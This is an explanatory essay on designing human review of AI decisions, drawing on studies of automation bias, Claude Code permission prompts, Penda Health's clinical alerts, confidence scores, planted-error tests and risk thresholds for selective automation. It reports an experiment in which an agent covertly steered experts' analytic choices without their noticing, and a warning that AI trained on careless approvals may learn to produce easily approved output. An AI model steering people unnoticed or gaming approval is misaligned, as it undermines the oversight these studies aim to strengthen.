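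The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors there. Because there were only two possible answers, tossing a coin would have caught about half. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in that block could have caught every error by giving the opposite answer.

In the first block, participants had the opposite problem of misclassifying sounds that the AI had classified correctly. The AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%. They must therefore have given wrong answers on 9.5% of the sounds the AI got right if they caught none of its errors, and on 21% if they caught all of them. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working unaided. So participants with AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone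 in any block.

Schlicker and colleagues could make the comparison with unaided people because half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a review design that makes people think for themselves. The researchers expected it to help people override bad recommendations, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap may be partly due to chance.

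The same group's unaided first answers didn't become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so participants could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. In the last block, there were two possible answers and the AI always picked the wrong one, so its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right. Every participant who switched to the AI's answer therefore gave up a correct diagnosis.

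Most participants did not notice the breakdown. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, average trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0, which is neutral on the five-point scale.

This was a laboratory task in which the AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order. A real fault might come and go, and doctors are often tired and rushed, so it would be harder to spot. But they would also have the patient in front of them, with symptoms and test results that might contradict the AI. The high share of students is less of a concern because more experienced participants did not do significantly better.

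### When there is no mistake to catch

Many professional decisions have no single right answer. An adjuster may have two reasonable ways to value a ruined carpet, and checking the AI's suggestion for errors won't tell her which to use. Her approval should still mean that she made the choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

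To test this assumption, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, a realistic analysis to carry out with Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

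- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs
- whether to compare the farms' changes over time or their levels of productivity, with adjustments
- whether to assess only the farms that had enrolled or the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

Both options were defensible in every choice. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the experiment, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

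The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had had no influence. Coin flips determined the agent's position, regardless of the merits of the case, so independent agreement can't explain the difference. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent would favour. Its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). By then, the earlier choices had largely determined the result. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the cooperative's board wanted a gain of only 3% to 4%. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82%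 of the recommendations to expand or discontinue from the agent's assigned positions on the four choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over the recommendation but lacked much of the real authority, because the coin flips strongly influenced what they recommended.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation therefore can't find out how much its reviewers rely on an AI just by asking them.

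These results don't mean that the analysts were wrong 86% of the time. Following a good argument for a defensible option is reasonable, especially for someone without a strong view, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. The experiment also can't show how often they would have accepted a real mistake.

Working with the agent may have improved the analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. It also reports median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they chose to, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

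The experiment has other limits. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. A more obvious limit is that the agent was secretly instructed to favour one side, unlike an ordinary agent. But when the researchers ran it without that instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent also consistently favours certain options. If every team in a field uses the same agent, they may all reach the same answer and mistake this for independent agreement.

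### Why do reviewers miss mistakes?

The simplest explanation for missed mistakes is that mistakes are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user spends ten seconds on each prompt. With a catch rate of 13.6%, she would need to answer about 7,400 prompts to stop one dangerous command, which would take over 20 hours. She also gets little practice at recognising dangerous commands, since she almost never sees one. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people in the heart-sound experiment followed the AI even though it was wrong on 15 of the last 20 recordings.

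Repetition makes the problem worse by turning approval into a habit. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is the clearest evidence, although it may partly reflect which testers had long sessions. Users also bypass the prompts, so they can't catch mistakes in the commands they no longer review. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for the doctors' errors, because their unaided accuracy stayed about the same over all 40 recordings.

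Anchoring is the influence of the first figure or opinion a person encounters on her later judgement. On 77% of the decisions in the farming experiment, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Guided review normally creates the same conditions. People are also poor at noticing the effect in themselves. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed the prices equally closely, but the students admitted the influence while the estate agents largely denied it.

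The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and most of the analysts who had already taken a side, dropped their own view when the AI disagreed. This suggests that anchoring was not the main cause. If it were, forming an opinion first should have helped them resist the AI.

Trust in the AI's stated accuracy may explain why. The doctors had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so when it contradicted them, they could reasonably suspect that they had misheard. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure contributed to this, but their experiment can't confirm it because every participant received the same figure. Still, a validation score describes how a system performed when it was tested, so a reviewer can't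 tell from it whether the system has since broken down.

Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes. In the farming experiment, neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six people is a very small group, but the result suggests that a machine's advice can harm the best reviewers' performance the most.

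But Claude Code users, who reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits before starting work. Permission prompts interrupt users in the middle of a task with technical details, and may come within a minute of each other. Plans come less often and describe the whole job, so users can compare them with what they want. Users know what they want better than the AI does, and a bad plan could waste an afternoon.

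The two percentages suggest that people's willingness to overrule an AI depends on what it asks them, but they don't measure how often users catch mistakes. Plans may contain more to object to, and a user can reject a good plan because she has changed her mind. The farming experiment fits the same pattern, since the analysts had no strong reason to prefer one measure of productivity and usually accepted the agent's choice. An insurance adjuster who clicks "approve" on 200 small payments is in much the same position as a user answering permission prompts. She would probably look more closely if the AI asked her to approve a plan for investigating one suspicious claim, because she would have her own idea of whom to call first.

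## How should a review be designed so that the person's decision counts?

Reviewers miss errors partly because of things the organisation controls, such as what the screen shows them first and how many files they must clear in a day. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, an insurance adjuster's decision counts if she can change what happens to a claim and her changes improve the results.

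### Who judges first?

An adjuster who sees the AI's recommendation to refuse a claim before assessing it may never form her own view. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested versions in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or click to request it. These people followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received an answer with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

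Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and they propose many remedies. In one, the reviewer records her own view before she sees the AI's. In a milder version, she chooses whether and when to see the AI's view. Another remedy is to ask her short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change her mind. Recording her view first also lets an insurer compare the adjuster's own decision, the AI's and the final one on the same claims.

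Judging first takes time because the adjuster must work through every file herself. The heart-sound experiment also showed that it doesn't guarantee she will stand by a correct answer, and she may stick to a wrong one. It makes the most sense for claims where she is likely to know something the AI doesn't.

An organisation can avoid the extra work by letting professionals do their job as usual and having the AI comment on the result. Clinics in Kenya and an AI conference have both tested this on a large scale.

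### Two field tests of AI as a second reader

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each time she finishes a section of the patient's record. If the model finds no problem, she sees a green tick. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern. She must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

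*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

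Installing the tool had not been enough. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues at resolving red alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, whose notes the AI checked silently.

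There are some reasons to doubt these results. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the notes more than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that may be due to chance.

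In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes directly. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over two weeks is therefore probably small.

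An expert panel in the same trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions justified in 28.4% of cases. The experts may not have known all the clinicians' reasons, but the clinicians had the final say and often used it to set aside good advice. Unlike in the earlier study, they received no extra incentives to act on the alerts.

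The tool can also help by prompting a clinician to go back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The AI could not listen to the heart, so it could help only by getting her to collect evidence it lacked.

The conference test involved peer reviewers, the researchers who judge submitted papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran it at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, and describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews checked by an AI system. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system commented on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It didn't see the reviewer's scores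 or propose any. A separate step removed petty comments, and the system posted only feedback that passed automated quality tests. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the system sent nothing on 2,692 reviews that it classed as already good enough, or on 829 where its comments failed the tests. But even if nobody revised any of those, the revision rate for all the reviews selected for feedback would be 22.4%. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative. This means reviewers explained their judgements better, but it doesn't establish that they judged the papers more accurately.

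In both studies, the AI commented on work that a professional had already done. The studies are evidence that a second reader can help, but neither compared this with showing the AI's answer first, so they don't show that it is the best arrangement.

### How should flags and uncertainty appear?

Every flag takes the reviewer's attention, so an organisation has to set a threshold for raising one. In Penda's early tests, red alerts appeared whenever a clinician left out details of the patient's history that local clinicians seldom record. Penda relaxed that rule, because clinicians may start ignoring alerts that appear too often, but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. It also added the green tick after finding that clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

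A flag is useful only if errors are more common where it appears. Korom and colleagues checked this by comparing the AI's final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
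| Choice of tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

The colours were a reasonable guide to risk for diagnosis and treatment, but no guide for the choice of tests. Even among diagnoses, a fifth of those marked green contained an error. The physicians found no error in more than half of those marked red, so a clinician who rejects a red alert may well be right.

Confidence scores raise the same issue. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is measured as the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration instead measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy on average. An AI that is right on 66% of claims and reports 66% confidence in every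 one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help an adjuster find the claims it got wrong.

In one experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four of the five AIs were 66% accurate and differed only in sensitivity. As sensitivity rose from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78%. The fifth AI was only 55% accurate but had a sensitivity of 0.99, and people who used it also reached 78%.

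A short calculation explains how a worse AI can be an equally good adviser. Suppose its confidence reveals perfectly when it is wrong. A person can then accept all its right answers and use her own judgement on the rest. If she spoils no right answers and corrects a share *h* of the wrong ones, the formula for joint accuracy becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

People using the 66%-accurate AI with the best signals were 53% accurate on their own. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they could have reached about 84% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53) by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it. With the 55%-accurate AI, people were 57% accurate alone and could have reached about 81% in the same way. In both cases, they achieved most of the possible gain.

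The participants learned the right answer after every animation, which adjusters rarely do after a claim, and the researchers generated the confidence scores instead of taking them from a working AI. Language models vary widely in sensitivity, and there is no settled way to get reliable confidence scores from them. Before showing adjusters a score, an insurer should therefore check on old claims whether the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low, because a score that doesn't track the AI's errors is a distraction.

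Explanations need similar care because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, they can be wrong, act as anchors and increase trust that the AI hasn't earned. A fluent paragraph on why a claim looks fraudulent is harder for an adjuster to check than two conflicting dates on an invoice, which take seconds. It is also easier to repeat, as the analysts in the farming experiment did with their agent's arguments.

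### One recommendation or several?

If the adjuster sees only a single recommendation to refuse a claim, their task becomes looking for something wrong with the refusal instead of working out what should happen to the claim. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians who receive one plausible diagnosis from an AI may be less likely to consider others, even when they should.

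Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, before a consequential step, the AI could show alternatives instead of one proposal to accept or reject. For the homeowner with the burst pipe, the screen might offer "refuse", "pay" and "ask the plumber about the date", with the evidence for each. This seems most useful when several options are defensible. But comparing options takes longer, and the AI still determines which ones appear. When one answer is plainly right, adding weak alternatives only creates work. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so an insurer should try both kinds of screen on claims with known outcomes before choosing.

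The effort needed to approve or overrule the AI can also affect the person's decision. If approving the AI's refusal of a claim takes one click but overruling it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a tired adjuster has a reason to approve it that has nothing to do with the claim. Requiring only a one-sentence reason for either decision would remove the difference. But people reviewing hundreds of routine payments would soon paste in the same sentence each time, so the requirement is better suited to decisions with serious consequences.

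Changing a decision is harder once the person has told someone about it. Penda first considered running its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Penda therefore ran the check as soon as the clinician finished typing. An insurer could likewise run its AI before the adjuster telephones the customer with a decision.

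### How many approvals should a person give?

Suppose an insurance adjuster has 200 files to approve in a working day of seven and a half hours, or two and a quarter minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 75, and she won't have time to check the other 125 however the screen is designed. The insurer has to hire more adjusters, send her fewer files or accept that most of her approvals are a formality.

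*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action of an AI agent. It recommends basing approval points on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing them as the agent proves reliable. Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI could finish a logical unit of work and submit it for review as a batch, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. An adjuster could then see the plumber's invoice, the proposed payment and the letter to the customer together, instead of approving each one separately. But she might skim a large batch as quickly as she would have clicked through the separate approvals.

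Asking people to check everything can also lead them to check badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for mistakes the AI tended to make or concentrated on borderline grades.

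Reviewers also need to know that their work changes something. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their corrections mattered. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with one another, but neither removed their doubt. The lecturer was still assessing the quality of the corrections, and the team used them to update the assistant only once, so the tutors saw little evidence that their work had an effect. A study of eight tutors can't show how common this problem is, but addressing it takes little effort. For example, an insurer can tell adjusters what happened to the claims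 on which they overruled the AI, which would also give them the feedback they need to learn when to overrule it.

### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

A well-designed screen achieves little if the reviewer's job leaves her unable to use it. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that human review in health care works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, partly because clinicians are too constrained to question what the AI produces. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which names four conditions for effective review. Applied to an adjuster, they are:

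- **Knowledge of the system.** She knows, for example, that the AI often misreads handwritten dates.
- **Time to assess its outputs.** Her daily quota leaves room to open the invoice.
- **Authority to challenge it.** She can overrule a refusal without damaging her standing at work.
- **Practical ability to intervene.** The letter waits until she has decided.

An adjuster with authority still can't intervene if refusals go out before she reaches the file. The four conditions leave out motivation. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe requirements from Sterz and colleagues, who add that a reviewer must control her own attention and want to do the job properly.

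Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and training in the errors to expect from the AI. They would not assign review to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved, and would drop productivity targets that penalize careful checking. Breaks and separate roles are useful because they don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains an AI on approvals from reviewers who have stopped reading closely, the AI may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

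An organisation can accidentally weaken reviewers' freedom to refuse an AI's advice. Penda ranked clinicians by how many visits they left with a red alert, which got more of them to act on good advice. But each of those visits counted the same whether the clinician had ignored the alert or had considered it and had a sound reason to disagree. If the AI's red alerts were mostly wrong, the same ranking would push clinicians into errors. A fairer ranking would exclude refusals that an independent colleague had checked and found justified.

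### Testing a review with planted errors

An insurer can test whether its reviews work by taking old claims with known outcomes, attaching a wrong AI suggestion to each, and mixing them into the normal queue. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones and be rare enough that adjusters don't become unusually alert. Staff should know that tests take place but not which claims are tests, and the system must stop decisions on test claims from reaching customers.

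Suppose the adjusters catch 45 of 60 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 75%, but another 60 would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the range is about 63% to 84%. Narrowing it to about five points on either side would take nearly 300 planted errors. The test is therefore more precise for a department than for any one adjuster. An adjuster who catches five out of six has a measured rate of 83%, but her range is 44% to 97%.

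The insurer also needs cases in which the AI was right, so that it can measure the spoil rate. If the AI is 95% accurate and the catch rate is 75%, review raises accuracy only if the spoil rate is below 3.9%. Suppose the adjusters wrongly change 4 of 200 correct outputs, or 2%. The 95% range for the spoil rate is then 0.8% to 5.0%, so review could still be lowering accuracy. If they changed 20 of 1,000, the range would be 1.3% to 3.1%. That is below the 3.9% limit, and also below the 3.3% limit that would apply if the true catch rate were only 63%.

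Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing planted errors could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining. They also point out that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. An adjuster whose bonus depended on her catch rate would have good reason to reject more claims, including honest ones. The tests also measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

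### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the AI, and it is tempting to use this figure instead. A low rate might mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If every override either corrects a wrong output or spoils a right one, then

override rate = (1 − *a*)*f* + *a·s*,

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f* the catch rate and *s* the spoil rate. Very different combinations can give the same result, as two invented claims departments illustrate.

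| | Careful department | Careless department |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 5% |
| Spoil rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Override rate | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 | 4.5 | 99.5 |

Both departments overrule the AI on fewer than one claim in 100, but the careless one makes 22 times as many wrong decisions, so a low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. A high rate doesn't show it either, since Penda's clinicians often disregarded advice that experts considered sound.

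Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for disagreement that fades during a session. Even these signs are ambiguous, because experienced adjusters work faster and a better AI gives them less to correct. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. When overrides become rarer, the AI has probably improved if adjusters still catch as many planted errors as before, but they have probably stopped looking if they catch fewer.

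## Which cases can the AI decide without review?

An insurance adjuster who can properly check only 75 of her 200 daily files should spend that time on the claims where she is most likely to prevent a costly mistake. Selective automation can direct her to them by letting the AI decide the claims on which it is unlikely to be wrong. To set this up, an insurer has to:

1. estimate the chance, *p*, that the AI is wrong on each claim
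2. check the estimates against old claims with known outcomes
3. set a threshold for *p*, below which the AI decides alone
4. audit a random sample of the claims the AI decided.

The threshold determines how good the estimates need to be, so it is the best place to start.

### Where should the threshold be?

Suppose a review costs *r*, mostly in the adjuster's time, and a wrong decision costs *L*. If the AI decides a claim alone, the expected cost is *pL*. If the adjuster reviews it, the insurer pays *r* and still bears the loss when the AI is wrong and she misses the error. With a catch rate of *f*, this comes to *r* + *p*(1 − *f*)*L*. Letting the AI decide is cheaper when

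*pL* < *r* + *p*(1 − *f*)*L*,

which simplifies to

*p* < *r*/(*fL*).

A review saves *fL* on average when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong too rarely, these savings don't cover the cost of the reviews that find no errors.

If an insurer pays $8 per review, each error costs $400, and reviews catch 60% of errors, a review saves $240 on average when the AI is wrong. Review is therefore worth its cost when the AI's chance of error is above 8/240, or 3.3%. The table applies this threshold to a queue of 10,000 claims in three risk groups.

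| Claims | Chance the AI is wrong | Expected AI errors | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if an adjuster reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 | $14,000 | $61,600 |
| 2,500 | 4% | 100 | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.35% on average | 235 | $94,000 | $117,600 |

Full automation costs $94,000 and full review costs $117,600. If the AI decides the first group and adjusters review the other two, the total is $70,000. An insurer that knew only the average error rate of 2.35% would have automated everything, because that rate is below the threshold, and would have paid $24,000 more. Reviewing the 500 riskiest claims saves $20,000 of that. Reviewing the middle group saves only $4,000, because its risk is barely above the threshold.

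The result depends on the catch rate. At 14%, about the rate at which testers caught a planted dangerous command in Claude Code, the same selective review costs $106,800, which is more than full automation. The adjusters' time still costs $24,000, but they prevent only 28 errors, worth $11,200. The threshold rises to 14.3%, so only the 500 riskiest claims are worth reviewing, and reviewing them saves only $1,600 compared with full automation. An insurer that assumes a good catch rate when setting its threshold could therefore pay for thousands of reviews that cost more than they save.

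The rule so far leaves out the spoil rate. If the adjusters spoil 1% of the AI's correct outputs, and each spoiled output costs $400, the threshold in the original example rises from 3.3% to 4.9%. The AI should then decide the 2,500 claims in the middle group without review as well.

### Can the insurer trust its estimates?

The insurer can estimate *p* from the AI's stated confidence, or with a separate statistical model that learns from past claims which features, such as handwritten invoices or large sums, go with errors. To check calibration, the insurer can see whether the AI was wrong on about 4% of the past claims with an estimate of 4%.

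The risk estimates must be accurate as well as correctly ranked, because the threshold is a fixed number. Suppose they rank the claims perfectly but put every risk at a tenth of its true value. The riskiest group in the queue would appear to have a 2% chance of error instead of 20%, and the AI would decide all 10,000 claims without review.

An estimate that was right last year can also go wrong when the cases change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The current cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed a new threshold. A trial run like this would let an insurer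 find such a problem before any customer received a wrong decision.

Audits have to continue after the launch, and the insurer should choose the claims at random. Once adjusters stop seeing low-risk claims, the insurer needs these audits to learn how often the AI gets them wrong and to update its estimates. Complaints are a poor substitute, because customers who receive money they weren't owed rarely complain.

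Suppose the insurer audits 600 of the 7,000 claims that the AI decided alone and finds three errors, a rate of 0.5%. The Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 1.5%, well below the 3.3% threshold. The audits must be more careful than ordinary reviews, because auditors who caught only 60% of errors, as reviewers do, would substantially underestimate the AI's error rate. Even if each audit costs twice as much as a review, the 600 audits add $9,600 and bring the total to $79,600, still well below the cost of automating or reviewing every claim.

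### What if some mistakes cost more than others?

A single figure for *L* ignores that wrongly refusing a claim can cost more than wrongly paying one. In the example, a wrong payment costs $400. A wrong refusal might leave a homeowner unable to repair her kitchen while the damp spreads, and then take weeks of argument to reverse. If that costs $2,000 in total, the threshold for refusals is 0.67%. The AI could therefore pay a claim with a 2% chance of error without review, but a person would need to review a refusal. In some fields, the law also restricts automatic refusals, however accurate the AI is.

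The rule protects customers only if *L* includes their losses. The insurer could easily make the mistake of counting only its own money. When a wrongly refused customer gives up, the insurer loses nothing and saves the payment, so refusals would appear to need hardly any review.

Errors that people can undo cost less. If half of the wrong payments are discovered and cost $50 each to recover, and the other half still cost $400 each, the average loss is $225 and the threshold rises to 5.9%.

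When harm is irreversible, the threshold is so low that the insurer can't tell whether the AI meets it. If a mistake costs $1 million and a review still costs $8 and catches 60% of errors, the AI should decide alone only when its chance of error is below one in 75,000. To be 95% confident of that, the insurer would need a record of about 225,000 similar cases without an error, and few organisations have that many cases with known outcomes.

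A better approach is to send every case with certain features to a person, whatever the estimate. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such rules for Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for antidepressants and similar drugs. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. These rules depend on the AI noticing the warning signs, so the patient's right to ask for a clinician is a useful second safeguard.

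Review alone is weak protection against irreversible harm, since a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses 40%. Making the harm reversible may help more. A software team can back up a database before an AI agent changes it, and an insurer can hold a large payment for a day. These measures reduce *L* whether a person or the AI makes the decision.

### What happens when the AI hands a case over?

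The threshold rule assumes that adjusters are equally good at catching errors on every claim, but some errors are much easier for them to find. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong about a blurred photograph, and an adjuster looking at the same photograph would catch only 5% of its errors. A review would save $2 on average and cost $8. On another claim, the AI has only a 3% chance of being wrong, but the adjuster can phone the plumber and would catch 90% of its errors. That review would save $10.80 on average. The insurer should review the second claim and automate the first, even though the AI is more likely to be wrong about the first.

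Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a system learns from records of both the AI's and people's decisions which cases it should pass to a person. Selective prediction is a simpler method that considers only the AI. It withholds predictions that may do harm, for example because they are uncertain, and leaves the person to decide without them. Amin and colleagues point out that work on learning to defer doesn't allow for the way the AI's involvement might change people's judgement.

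*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people decide as usual when an AI withholds its advice. In the study, 259 hospital clinicians read cases based on real patients admitted with respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They worked through three cases without AI, then six with it.

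The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups for these six patients. One group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Everyone in this group had to confirm that they understood the message was not an opinion either way. The table shows how both groups did on the conditions for which the AI withheld its predictions from the second group.

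| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Or the predictions that were shown may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

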